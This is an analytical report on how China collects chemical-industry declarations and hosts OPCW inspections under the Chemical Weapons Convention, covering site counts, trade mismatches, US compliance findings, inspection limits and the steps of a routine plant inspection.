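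City officials see no reason to visit. A provincial reviewer notices that output is a third above the forecast, finds the August change report and accepts the figure. The province sends its results to Beijing in mid-February, and by the end of March China includes the site in its national declaration.

The OPCW receives less detail than Beijing does. For this chemical, China declares that the site made between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. It also adds the site's 1,200 tonnes to the national total, where the OPCW cannot tell them apart from other companies' output.

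### Training and rehearsals

The routine depends on thousands of people in companies and local offices knowing what to do. China (2023) reports that it trains local governments and companies and gives them guidance on inspections. It also held events in 2022 for the Convention's twenty-fifth anniversary, with more than 220,000 participants, though that figure measures publicity rather than how many people can fill in a declaration correctly. Under the 2025 standards, local authorities are to train companies in reporting and work out the details according to local conditions.

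The training matters in places like Xinjiang, where companies are mostly small or medium-sized, widely scattered and uneven in their technical standards, according to a notice on the new Order 48 from the region's industry department. The department told local offices to find out which companies in their areas made or used monitored chemicals, and to make sure that each had someone in charge of declarations and a plan for receiving international inspectors.

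Three years earlier, on 29 August 2016, a team in Xinjiang rehearsed an OPCW inspection at a petrochemical plant in Urumqi that belongs to the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation. The National CWC Implementation Office's *Jin Shubo Supervised Xinjiang Inspection Exercise by NCIO* (2025) describes the exercise. The mock inspectors spoke English and used an interpreter, as a real team might. A plant representative briefed them and answered their questions. They toured the production facilities, control room, laboratory and maintenance workshop, then went through annual statements, monthly reports, logs, ledgers and the business licence. They concluded that the plant's activities matched its declaration and that it had no Schedule 1 chemicals.

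About 50 people from local authorities and major companies watched the exercise. It was probably useful practice for them, since a company that has never met an OPCW team may not know which records to prepare or who should answer questions. It shows much less about whether an inspection would catch a false declaration, because the regional authorities had prepared for the visit in advance and the host was a large state-owned company, far better staffed than the small private firms that worried Xinjiang's officials. Jin Shubo, the senior MIIT official who supervised the exercise, said that it had identified problems, but none are described in the account.

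### AI plans and working tools

MIIT has said it wants to use AI in this work. At the opening of a four-day workshop in Hangzhou on 1 September 2026, Vice Minister Xie Yuansheng said that China would work with other countries on AI "public goods" for the prohibition of chemical weapons, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). He also said that China was trying to build a transparent and trustworthy "new AI ecosystem" for implementing the Convention. Nearly 50 participants from 31 countries attended the workshop.

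These were statements of intent. Neither the English report nor Xinhua's Chinese report mentions an AI tool that companies or officials already use for declarations, or a date for introducing one.

The workshop was the second of its kind. Participants at the first, in Shanghai in June 2025, recommended that the OPCW consider using AI in its own work, according to OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). They also saw some working technology, including an online tool that maps ways to synthesise a chemical, and heard about robots that patrol industrial sites, but none of this technology processed declarations. The Secretariat said that it was examining whether AI could help review countries' draft laws, and that it was supporting four research projects on chemical identification and forensics. Wang (2025) reported in *China's role in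 chemical safety hailed* that the OPCW's Director-General praised China's "artificial intelligence-driven efforts" to support the Convention, but the praise she describes was for training and international cooperation.

The online reporting system is the tool that demonstrably works, and MIIT's 2025 standards do not mention AI in it. The only automatic calculation they describe multiplies a product's weight by its concentration. Under the standards, human reviewers in the provinces make the comparisons between years, companies and permits. Software could plausibly help them, especially in provinces with many plants, but MIIT has not announced a system that does this.

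## How many plants does China declare, and could some be missing?

China's latest published count is 1,450 plant sites, from its 2023 declaration of activities in 2022. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that 1,390 of them were large enough for routine inspection, about 28 per cent of the world's inspectable sites. Some plants are probably missing from the list, because Chinese law gives officials little power over companies that make ordinary organic chemicals, but there seems to be no public estimate of how many.

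### The count since 2008

| China's declaration | Sites declared | Sites open to routine inspection | Share of world total, according to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in March 2008 | 1,855 | 1,737 | About a third |
| Filed in 2015, for 2014 | 1,425 | – | A quarter of declared sites |
| Filed in 2023, for 2022 | 1,450 | 1,390 | About 28 per cent of inspectable sites |

The 2008 figures come from a Chinese report quoted in *China Chemical Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The 2015 total is in China's implementation report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, and the share is in the preface by the National CWC Implementation Office. The 2016 edition, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, gives a world total of 5,220 industrial facilities, declared by 82 states, so China's share was probably a little over a quarter.

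Of the 1,425 facilities in the 2015 declaration, 38 were for Category 2 chemicals, 176 for Category 3 and 1,211 for Category 4. The Category 4 facilities, which make discrete organic chemicals (DOCs), made up 85 per cent of the list. China declared its two Schedule 1 facilities separately. Both belong to the military's Institute of Chemical Defence, so neither is a commercial plant.

China has filed further declarations since 2023, but its recent publications give no new total. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, repeats that China has more declared industrial facilities than any other member but doesn't give a number.

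China's list shrank by 430 facilities, or 23 per cent, between 2008 and 2015, which is odd because its chemical industry was expanding rapidly. Other countries' lists don't seem to have shrunk in the same way. China's own figures for its share of the world total imply that the rest of the world had roughly 3,500 inspectable sites in both 2008 and 2023.

The drop has several possible innocent explanations. Small plants may have closed or merged, and companies may have learned that some of their products were not DOCs. The 2008 figure might also include sites that had already stopped production. The unit may have changed too, since China called its entries "facilities" in 2008 and 2015 but "plant sites" in 2023. But the totals would look the same if a few hundred plants had stopped reporting.

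Filing on time doesn't show that China's declarations are complete. The Foreign Ministry says that China has filed every declaration on time, and the OPCW (2025) lists it among the 21 states, out of 24 with Schedule 1 facilities, that met the October 2025 deadline for forecasts. Under a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, China has filed a report every year since 1989. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), none of those reports has mentioned two sites where the United States believes China once made biological weapons. The comparison with chemical declarations is loose, because the biological reports are a political commitment and nobody inspects the sites.

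### Where the plants are and who owns them

China's 2015 implementation report charts the number of declared facilities in each province. The Foreign Ministry says inspections are spread widely across the country, which it presents as a burden on the officials who host them.

Ownership is harder to determine because none of the published totals separates private, state-owned and foreign-owned plants. The white paper refers to inspections of "civilian" facilities, but this only distinguishes them from military sites, so it includes plants such as a refinery owned by the central government.

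Production licences could provide a partial count. Each licence names the company that holds it, and a researcher could look up that company's owners in the business register. The licences would cover producers of Category 2, Category 3 and PSF chemicals, but not makers of other DOCs. The share of the list they would cover is unknown, because the 2015 figures don't separate PSF producers from the rest of the 1,211 Category 4 facilities. It could be as little as 15 per cent if hardly any of those facilities made PSF chemicals.

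Private companies are probably among the declared sites. The law makes no exception for them, and Xinjiang's industry department described the companies it had to train as mostly small or medium-sized. But the published record doesn't show whether private companies make up a fifth of the declared sites or four fifths, which weakens the case for citing this system as proof that China can make private companies report.

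### Why most chemical companies are not on the list

China has the world's largest chemical industry, with tens of thousands of companies, but it declares only 1,450 sites. Most of the difference has a legitimate explanation.

Many companies make only chemicals that they don't have to declare. Sulphuric acid, caustic soda and ammonia contain no carbon, so a factory that makes only these has nothing to declare. Nor does a refinery that makes only hydrocarbons. Other companies only trade or store chemicals, or mix bought ingredients into paint, shampoo or glue. They don't have to declare unless they use enough of a Schedule 2 chemical.

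Many of the rest are small producers that fall below the thresholds. A huge site with a dozen production lines under one operator counts only once, so China's share of the world's declared sites doesn't have to match its share of the world's chemical output.

A good test of whether the declaration is complete would compare it with an independent list of Chinese sites that make more than 200 tonnes of DOCs a year. The total number of chemical companies is a poor substitute because most of them could legitimately be left out.

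For most DOCs, the threshold for inspection is also the threshold for declaration, so a site that makes 220 tonnes of aspirin but claims to make only 190 drops out of the declaration altogether. Only 60 of the 1,450 sites in the 2023 declaration were below the inspection threshold, but this doesn't show that few companies understate their production to avoid inspectors, because sites like the aspirin plant wouldn't be among the 60. A site that did the same with a Schedule 3 chemical would still be declared, so the OPCW would know that it existed.

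### How an omitted plant could come to light

A company might leave itself out of the declarations by mistake, and new products make this more likely. According to China, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat has reported rapid growth at sites that deal with a family of phosphorus compounds on Schedule 2 (entry 2B04), as manufacturers replace flame retardants that contain halogens. These sites now make up 60 to 70 per cent of all declared Schedule 2 facilities worldwide. A plastics company that switches to one of the new flame retardants could fall under the Convention for the first time without anyone there having heard of the treaty.

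Trade data can expose some omissions. Suppose a plant in China makes 500 tonnes of triethanolamine, doesn't report it, and smuggles it to a buyer in Vietnam under another name. If the buyer declares the import correctly, Vietnam's import figure will be 500 tonnes higher than China's export figure, and the Secretariat can ask both governments why.

If the plant instead sells through one of China's designated trading firms, the firm reports the export and the two countries' figures agree. The Secretariat sees nothing wrong unless China's exports of the chemical exceed what its declared production and imports could supply. Chinese officials could more easily notice the missing plant, because they could ask the trading firm who its supplier was and find that the supplier had filed no report. If the plant sells only within China, there is no foreign figure to compare.

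States also declare trade only in scheduled chemicals, so there are no declared trade figures to check for the plants that made up 85 per cent of China's 2015 list. An undeclared aspirin factory could export all its output without creating a mismatch in the OPCW's records.

Business directories would be more useful for these plants. A company that wants customers has to advertise its products, and it often advertises its capacity too. The Secretariat, or a provincial official with a list of the companies that report, could search trade directories and company websites for large DOC producers that don't report. An outside researcher couldn't check which producers report, because China publishes totals without plant names. Advertised capacity is also weak evidence of production, since a company might claim 1,000 tonnes to impress buyers and make only 100.

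Officials can also compare reports with government records. Production licences help only with products that need one, but safety and environmental permits should cover a wider range of plants. These permits are probably the best domestic check on ordinary DOC producers, if the industry department asks other departments for them.

The remaining ways to discover undeclared production are tips and accidents. A competitor or a former employee may know that a plant makes more than it reports. An accident can also attract attention, as it apparently did at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory that spilled nitrogen mustard 2, a Schedule 1 chemical. According to NTI, the State Department's 2010 compliance report cited the case as a possible violation. Nitrogen mustard 2 is also the cancer drug chlormethine, so a drug company could have had a legitimate reason to handle it. But NTI says the factory should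 have declared the chemical even if it made it only briefly, as a step towards something else.

This is the most specific public claim about an undeclared activity at a commercial plant in China, but it is a single case that became known because something went wrong. NTI doesn't name the factory, give the quantity, or explain how the matter ended.

If another government suspects an omission, it can raise the matter without demanding a challenge inspection. According to a briefing paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Chemical Weapons (Convention) Bill*, a state may have to clarify activities that make another member doubt its compliance, even if it never declared them. The United States prefers to start with this kind of diplomacy and treats a challenge inspection as an escalation. The OPCW (2025) reports that no state requested a challenge inspection in 2024, so a plant missing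 from the list faced little risk of being found that way.

### Errors at the plants on the list

In the English version of its position paper, China uses the phrase "falsely declared", which sounds like an accusation of fraud, for the errors that OPCW inspectors find most often, such as wrong product codes, capacities and numbers of plants. China attributes these errors to states interpreting the requirements differently, and it wants the Secretariat to write clearer guidance on describing a plant's activities, measuring its capacity, and classifying DOC sites. That explanation is believable for most of the errors. A company has little to gain by choosing the wrong three-digit code for a dye, and experts can disagree about whether two connected production lines are one plant or two. Capacity is more sensitive, because a company that understates it could hide spare equipment.

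All of these errors were at sites that a state had already declared, because those are the sites inspectors visit, so undeclared plants can't appear among them, however many such plants exist. The errors are good evidence that the forms are confusing, but we can infer almost nothing from them about whether every plant has been declared. China's DOC catalogue should help with both problems, but only if a company knows to check it.

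### Trade figures that don't match

China argues that the mismatches between states' trade declarations are mostly technical. In its position paper, China says many OPCW meetings have concluded that the mismatches result from different national procedures for adding up imports and exports, not from neglect or deliberate falsehood.

Even an honestly reported shipment can produce two mismatches. Suppose a Chinese company ships 50 tonnes of triethanolamine to a German buyer through Rotterdam. China might record an export to the Netherlands, but the Netherlands records no import because the containers only changed ships there. Germany records an import from China, but China has no matching record of an export to Germany.

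China has proposed that the Secretariat set a standard way of collecting the data, with common rules for telling a destination from a transit country and for handling shipments around the new year. It also wants member states to discuss mismatches at their regular meetings. These proposals seem sensible. If they removed most of the innocent mismatches, the rest would be more informative, and someone might have time to investigate them.

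But neglect does play a part, and China goes too far if it means otherwise. The OPCW's list of causes includes National Authorities that lack the legal power to demand figures from traders. A government that has gone decades without passing the necessary law has been neglectful, and such neglect isn't rare. According to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), 68 member states had not told the OPCW by July 2023 that they had laws covering all the basic measures, which include controls on transfers of scheduled chemicals.

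China has such laws and channels this trade through designated firms, so when its figures disagree with those of a country without a working system, the other country may well have made the error. But China's paper gives no numbers for its own mismatches, so we can't check whether it does better than other large traders. It is also unclear how a meeting of diplomats could establish that none of the mismatches was intentional, since a deliberately false figure looks the same as a careless one in a table of national totals.

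In November 2023, member states adopted a decision, co-sponsored by the United States, that requires the OPCW's Director-General to report to them every year on transfers of scheduled chemicals.

### Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan

Hong Kong and Macao declare through Beijing, but the published Chinese totals don't show whether any of the 1,450 sites are in either territory.

Hong Kong probably has few plants to declare. Before proposing its law in 2001, the Hong Kong government surveyed manufacturers, traders, hospitals, research institutions and laboratories in 1998 and again in 2001. Only a small number handled chemicals that the law would cover, and most of those were importers. A survey like this is also a good way to find businesses that don't know the rules apply to them, though it depends on their answers.

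The 2001 bill was in some ways stricter than the mainland's rules. Operators of plants that handle scheduled chemicals would need permits, and those that made DOCs above the threshold would have to notify the government. Both would have to keep records for at least three years, whereas the mainland's Order 48 requires only one year for DOCs. The bill would also let the government demand information for a declaration from any person. With a warrant, customs officers could search premises that had no permit and had sent no notification, which would let them investigate a plant that had not declared itself. The government created 18 posts for the work, costing HK$12.2 million a year.

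The bill came more than four years after the Convention took effect. Until then, Hong Kong relied mainly on import and export licences, which its government admitted fell short of the treaty's requirements. The government could track trade fairly well, but it lacked the legal authority to collect from producers all the information a declaration required.

Hong Kong is a port city with few chemical plants, so trade matters more there than production. In June 2009, the OPCW's then Director-General, Rogelio Pfirter, called the way Hong Kong customs tracked transfers of scheduled chemicals "exemplary", according to NTI's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012). He was speaking at a workshop that the Hong Kong government had organised, so some of the praise was probably politeness.

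*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says only that Macao has issued its own regulations and orders and files its declarations on time through the central government.

The same page has a heading on how the Convention applies in "Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan", but the text below it never mentions Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China but does not govern it, so MIIT can't require chemical companies there to fill in its forms. Taiwan's government is not a member of the Convention. Taiwan's chemical plants are therefore almost certainly outside China's total, and no other member declares them. This is a large gap in the OPCW's coverage, but it is unrelated to how well China collects data from companies it can regulate.

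### What the United States alleges

The State Department reports to Congress every year on whether other countries comply with the Convention. Its findings on China have changed a good deal, and most concern weapons programmes or military research.

| US report | Finding on China | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| For 2001 | An active offensive research programme, a possible undeclared stockpile and undeclared facilities | Weapons programme |
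| 2005 | An ability to mobilise production, but too little information to tell whether offensive research was active | Weapons programme |
| 2010 | No confirmation that China had fully declared its past activities | Past weapons programme |
| 2010 | The nitrogen mustard spill | Commercial plant |
| 2011 | An accurate declaration of the past programme | Past weapons programme |
| 2012 | No compliance issue listed | – |
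| 2024 | The United States "cannot certify" that China has met its obligations | Military research |

NTI summarises the findings from 2001 to 2012. When China joined the Convention, it declared that it had once run a small offensive programme and had since dismantled it. The United States doubted for a decade that this declaration was complete, but in 2011 it accepted China's account of its past programme.

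The current dispute is instead about Chinese military interest in drugs and toxins. The United States first reported in 2021 that it could not certify China's compliance. In its April 2024 report, covering 2023, the State Department says that scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, which can incapacitate or kill people. It also says that other Chinese organisations were doing military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. All of this could have defensive or medical purposes, and the department doesn't claim to have ruled them out.

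In that report, the State Department certified Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria as non-compliant, but not China. The department's 2025 report on arms control treaties in general similarly distinguishes a "violation" from a "compliance concern", where the facts or the law remain uncertain. The case against China looks like a compliance concern.

The department completed its next report on chemical weapons on 15 April 2025 (Bruce, 2025, *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*). The American complaint doesn't seem to have changed much. Bonnie Jenkins, an American under-secretary of state, raised the same research on pharmaceutical agents and toxins at an OPCW conference in November 2024, according to the Washington Times (2025).

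China replied to the earlier American complaint in talks in November 2023, saying that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. The complaint, however, was about military research. China had also opposed a 2021 OPCW decision against spraying drugs of this kind for law enforcement. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for law enforcement if the types and quantities suit that purpose.

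The Chinese Foreign Ministry says that every OPCW inspection has confirmed China's strict compliance. The United States has suspicions about research in China's military laboratories, but inspections of commercial plants can't resolve that dispute. Those suspicions also aren't evidence that a commercial producer, such as a pesticide company in Shandong, is hiding its output.

Older American complaints did involve commercial companies, mostly over their exports. From 1997 to 2005 the United States repeatedly sanctioned Chinese entities it suspected of trade related to chemical weapons, after accusing Chinese firms of selling weapons ingredients and production equipment to Iran. In the 2010s, NTI blamed weak enforcement on a shortage of expertise and money, and on local officials who may not want to confront powerful state-owned companies. The few cases that Chinese authorities had made public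 suggested problems with small and medium-sized firms too. Officials who struggle to police companies' exports may also struggle to find out what those companies make, although China has since tightened its export laws.

The unclassified 2024 report doesn't accuse China of leaving commercial plants out of its declaration. That is some evidence that none are missing, because the United States has intelligence agencies watching China and is willing to criticise it in public. The evidence is weaker because the State Department keeps some of its findings in classified reports. American analysts are also looking for weapons, so they could easily overlook an undeclared aspirin factory or decide that it wasn't worth mentioning.

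## Why is China inspected more than any other country, and what do the inspections test?

OPCW inspectors had visited civilian industrial sites in China 508 times by the end of 2024, according to China's State Council Information Office. China was the first member to pass 500 such inspections. It is inspected more than any other country mainly because it has declared the most sites. It receives fewer inspections per declared site than average, though, because the treaty limits how many inspections one country can receive at the most common kinds of plant.

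### Two kinds of inspection in one total

Chinese officials often quote a larger number. The latest figure, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is 710 inspections by March 2025. It also includes inspections of the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. In those inspections, the OPCW checks how old weapons are stored and destroyed, so they don't test whether a pesticide plant has filed an honest report.

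| Up to | All inspections | Industry | Other, mainly abandoned weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 429 | 329 | 100 |
| End of 2016 | 467 | 360 | 107 |
| April 2023 | 621 | 475 | 146 |
| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 | 193 |
| March 2025 | 710 | – | – |

The first two rows come from China's yearly implementation reports, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* and the chapter *On-site Inspections by OPCW* in the 2016 edition. Both give the total number of inspections and the number for abandoned weapons. The industry figure is the difference between them, so it may include a few inspections of the military's Schedule 1 facilities. The April 2023 figures come from the Foreign Ministry's 2023 implementation report.

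The totals in the two yearly reports don't quite match. China had 429 inspections by the end of 2015 and another 39 in 2016, which makes 468, but the 2016 report gives 467. For abandoned weapons, there were 100 inspections by the end of 2015 and 11 more in 2016, which makes 111, but the report gives 107. The difference of one could be a typing error. The difference of four is harder to explain, unless officials moved some older inspections from one category to the other.

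The later figures are harder to reconcile. Between April 2023 and the end of 2024, the total rose by 80 and the industry count by only 33, which leaves 47 other inspections. The OPCW counted 13 inspections of abandoned weapons in China in all of 2024, so the other 34 would have to fit into the last eight months of 2023. China may have changed what it counts as civilian industry between the two publications, for example by taking out the military's Schedule 1 facilities. The exact industry count is therefore unreliable, but the figure of about 500 is sound, since the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, also records that the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024.

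The number of inspections in China will keep growing whatever happens at chemical plants, because Japan still has to destroy chemical weapons it abandoned there. By the end of 2024, Japan had destroyed 118,620 of the roughly 153,700 abandoned weapons that the two countries had declared. The current destruction plan expires in 2027, and Japan has already missed four deadlines, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

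### How the OPCW picks a plant

The OPCW's Secretariat decides how often to inspect Schedule 2 sites based on risk. Under Part VII of the treaty's Verification Annex, as reproduced in Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold gets an initial inspection, normally within a year of its first declaration, and further inspections later. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British companies, says the Secretariat considers the risk suggested by a site's declaration and when inspectors last came. British Schedule 2 sites have been inspected every three to four years on average.

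The Secretariat uses a weighted lottery to choose which Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) to inspect. For Schedule 3 sites, Part VIII of the Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, requires random selection weighted by fair geographical spread and by what the Secretariat knows about the chemical, the site and the work done there. A site in both categories could previously be selected in both draws. Under a method the Secretariat set out in 2014, an inspection in either category counts for both, which makes a second inspection less likely.

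The geographical weight makes a plant more likely to be selected if its country has few plants. If the software gave every site an equal chance, more than a quarter of those it selected would be in China, and many small countries would wait decades for an inspection. The Executive Council decided in 2011 that no country with inspectable industry should go more than about eight years between inspections, which also shifts inspections towards countries with few plants.

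These weights may matter less in future. According to China's 2023 position paper, the Secretariat expected the number of countries with unvisited OCPFs to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years. As smaller countries run out of unvisited sites, more of the draws should land in countries with long lists, though there is a limit on how many can land in China.

### The limit of 20

Paragraph 16 of Part VIII limits the combined number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a country can receive in a calendar year. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites in those two classes, or 20, whichever is lower. Part IX, which covers OCPFs, contains the same rule in the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

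China's 2015 declaration listed 176 Schedule 3 facilities and 1,211 OCPFs, a total of 1,387. Three plus five per cent of that total is about 72. The inspection limit is 20 because the lower figure applies.

The inspection figures match this exactly. China received 11 inspections at Schedule 3 sites and 9 at OCPFs in 2015, and 7 and 13 in 2016, for a combined 20 each year.

Countries with few such sites can get far more inspections per site. A country with 40 could receive five visits a year, or one for every eight sites. A country with 340 reaches the fixed limit of 20 visits, or one for every 17 sites. China's 20 visits amount to one for every 69 sites, or 1.4 per cent a year. If every Chinese site had an equal chance each year, each would have about a 13 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years.

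Because of the limit, China could declare another 500 ordinary chemical plants without receiving any extra inspections from the lottery. Declaring them would mean more paperwork for the government, but it has little reason to leave them out just to avoid inspectors. An individual company still has that reason, because the lottery can't select a plant that isn't declared.

No such national limit applies to Schedule 2 sites. China had declared only 38 of these sites, and they received 7 inspections in 2015 and 8 in 2016.

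| Class | China's declared facilities, 2015 | Inspections in China, 2015 and 2016 | Average share inspected per year | Share of inspectable facilities inspected worldwide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 38 | 7 and 8 | 20% | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 176 | 11 and 7 | 5% | 3% |
| OCPFs | 1,211 | 9 and 13 | 0.9% | 3% |

China's Schedule 2 sites were inspected at about the same rate as other countries', but its OCPFs, the ordinary plants that make up most of its list, were inspected at roughly a third of the world rate. The years differ, and China's percentages would be a little higher if the table left out sites below the inspection threshold, but the difference for OCPFs is still large.

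### What being "most inspected" means

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections worldwide in each of 2015 and 2016. China received 27 of them in 2015 and 28 in 2016, or between 11 and 12 per cent, while it had about a quarter of the world's declared sites.

China's share of inspections later seems to have fallen. China reported 75 industry inspections "since 2018" in its position paper, up to the end of 2022. The OPCW made 804 worldwide in those five years, so China received about 9 per cent of them, although it had 28 per cent of the inspectable sites. This assumes that the 75 include the inspections made in 2018 itself, which they probably do. Otherwise the running totals would leave only about 40 inspections for 2017, 2018 and early 2023 combined, when China had been receiving nearly 30 a year.

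On the same assumption, India was inspected more than China in that period. It received 83 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022, according to a yearly table from NACWC, India's National Authority, and is still ahead without the three at Schedule 1 facilities. The pandemic distorts the comparison, because the OPCW's worldwide total fell to about 80 in both 2020 and 2021, and travel restrictions differed between countries.

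India also reaches the limit. Its Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections came to 20 in 2014 and 2017, 19 in four other years, and never more than 20. Apart from Schedule 2 inspections, two countries at the same limit will receive similar numbers of inspections even if their industries are very different.

Most of China's overall lead therefore dates from before 2016. By the end of 2015, China had received 329 industry inspections and India 216, a difference of 113. By the end of 2024, China had received 508. India had already received 383 by June 2024, so the difference at the end of the year was at most 125. India received only 26 inspections in the Convention's first nine years, so China may have built up much of its lead then.

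The number of inspections in China follows from the rules and the size of its declared industry. These are routine inspections, which a member can't refuse, and most of them come from a lottery. The record therefore doesn't mean that the OPCW suspects China of anything or that China has volunteered for more scrutiny than others.

China has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants several hundred times over more than 25 years. This required a working system of notices, escorts and prepared companies in many parts of the country. The 28 industry inspections of 2016 took place in ten provinces and cities, although 18 of them were in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong, on the east coast. However, inspectors have not visited most of the listed sites. Even if each of the 508 inspections had been at a different site, they would have reached little more than a third of the 1,390 sites that were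 open to inspection in 2022. The true share is smaller, because inspectors keep going back to Schedule 2 sites.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, and its members have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. China is unlikely to receive many of the extra 41. It was already at its limit of 20 when the world total was last 241, so only more Schedule 2 inspections, which don't count toward that limit, could take it much above its 2015 and 2016 totals.

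### A visit to the pesticide maker

Suppose the lottery picks the pesticide maker from the earlier example, which produced 1,200 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride in 2026. Inspectors are due on a Monday in June 2027. The UK guide describes how such visits work in Britain. The same treaty rules apply in China, where Chinese officials escort the inspectors.

The Secretariat must notify China at least 120 hours, or five days, before inspectors reach a Schedule 3 plant or an OCPF (other chemical production facility). The minimum is 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site. For a Schedule 1 facility, it is 24 hours before the team lands in China. The company being inspected uses the time to find its records and the people who can explain them.

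An inspection team usually has two to four inspectors. When the team arrives at the airport, officials check the inspectors' passports and their mandate, a document signed by the OPCW's Director-General that names the plant and sets out what the team will verify. They also compare the team's equipment with an approved list. The equipment travels in sealed bags to prevent tampering. The host government then has 12 hours to get the team to the plant.

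The company has up to three hours to brief the inspectors on the site, though one is usually enough. They need the briefing because China's declaration contains almost nothing about how the plant works. The company shows a map, explains what each building does, and describes how it arrived at the figures it reported. The inspectors then set up in a room that they can lock and seal whenever they leave.

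**Tour.** The inspectors propose an inspection plan and walk through the plant. At a Schedule 3 site they may look at the raw material stores, the pipes feeding the reactors, the outside of the reactors, the control equipment, and the areas for waste and rejected product. They can ask operators questions but don't touch the controls.

Inspectors also look at areas that have little to do with production, such as the first-aid room. The UK guide advises Schedule 2 companies to be ready to show their stock of medicines, gas detectors, and the filters on fume cupboards and ventilation. This is probably because anyone making a nerve agent would want better protection than making a pesticide requires. A plant with unusually heavy air filtration would have to explain why it needs it.

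The team's visit focuses on the plant that makes the phosphorus trichloride. If the team wants to enter another workshop on the site to clear up a doubt, it must agree with Chinese officials on how much access it gets. Part IX, as reproduced by Acts Online, also gives the host state the right to manage access at OCPFs. A company may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, log off computers, or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It may also let inspectors choose a few files at random instead of reading them all. The UK guide warns companies to use these measures sparingly, since routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

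**Records.** After the tour, the inspectors go through the production logs, sales invoices, delivery notes and stock counts for 2026 and for 2027 so far. At a Schedule 2 site they would go back three years. For scheduled chemicals, they check whether what the plant had at the start of the year, plus what it made or bought, equals what it used, sold, lost or still had at the end.

Say the plant began 2026 with 30 tonnes in its tanks and made another 1,200. It turned 1,180 tonnes into pesticides, lost 15 as waste, and ended the year with 35. The opening stock and production add up to 1,230 tonnes, and so do the pesticide use, waste and closing stock. But if the pesticide records accounted for only 1,050 tonnes, 130 tonnes would be missing, and the team would want to know where they went.

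This check is much simpler at an OCPF. Inspectors only need to confirm the total amount of discrete organic chemicals the site made in the previous year, and don't have to trace where each chemical went.

The treaty lets inspectors at a Schedule 3 site see records only where they and the host government agree that it would help. This is less of an obstacle in China because Order 48 requires inspected companies to give the team the data it needs.

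**Sampling.** The inspectors will probably not take samples. The OPCW took samples at 6 of its 200 industry inspections in 2024 and at none in 2021 or 2022. In 2015 and 2016 it took them at 11 inspections a year, including one each year at a Schedule 2 site in China.

When an inspection includes sampling, plant workers take the sample while the inspectors and their escorts watch. The inspectors then test it for scheduled chemicals that the plant hasn't declared. They bring their own instruments, need a laboratory of about 20 square metres, and usually have two extra team members. If the result is unclear, the sample can go to an outside laboratory designated by the OPCW, but only with the host government's consent.

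The inspection can last up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site or OCPF and 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site, unless both sides agree to extend it. The team then has up to 24 hours to write its preliminary findings. The company and the officials read the draft, suggest corrections, and agree how confidential it should be. They also check that the inspectors have wiped their computers and are not taking any papers without the plant's consent. A final report usually follows within two weeks.

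### What the inspectors can find out

An inspection is a good way to confirm that a plant exists, that it is the kind of plant the government declared, and that its paperwork makes sense. A team of trained chemists can tell a pesticide line from a storage depot, and can see whether two production lines have been merged since the last declaration or whether the company uses a Schedule 2 chemical that it forgot to report.

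The exact output of a Schedule 3 plant is harder for inspectors to check, because China declares only a range for it. If the pesticide maker had made 3,000 tonnes instead of 1,200, its site declaration would still be correct, although China's national total would be too low. The inspectors might notice the difference while balancing the quantities. But a company could pass this test if its books understated raw materials, output and sales by the same proportion, unless the team noticed that the plant was too busy for its stated production.

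The inspectors' most important task is to look for Schedule 1 chemicals. An inspection can make secret production at a declared site riskier and more expensive, because the company would have to hide equipment, waste, protective gear and purchases from experts, but it can't rule out such production completely. A company that had made a small batch of a weapons agent in March would have five days' notice of a June visit to clear away what was left. Chemical traces might survive the cleaning, but inspectors who don't take samples won't find them. Inspectors also can't know what the plant will make after they leave.

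Routine inspections can reveal sites that were listed by mistake but not sites missing from the list, because inspectors visit only listed sites. In 2024, three of the OPCW's 137 OCPF inspections turned out to be at facilities that were not subject to inspection and were listed only because of declaration errors.

### Does every report show that China complied?

China claims in its position paper that all the inspection reports show it faithfully fulfilling its obligations. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a failure. The UK guide describes three grades of problem that inspectors can record.

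| Grade | Typical case | Industry inspections with this result, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Further information needed | Wrong address, product code or number of plants | 108 |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant or scheduled chemical on the site, or a seriously wrong quantity | 11 |
| Uncertainty | Too few records to balance the quantities, or too little access to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals | 0 |

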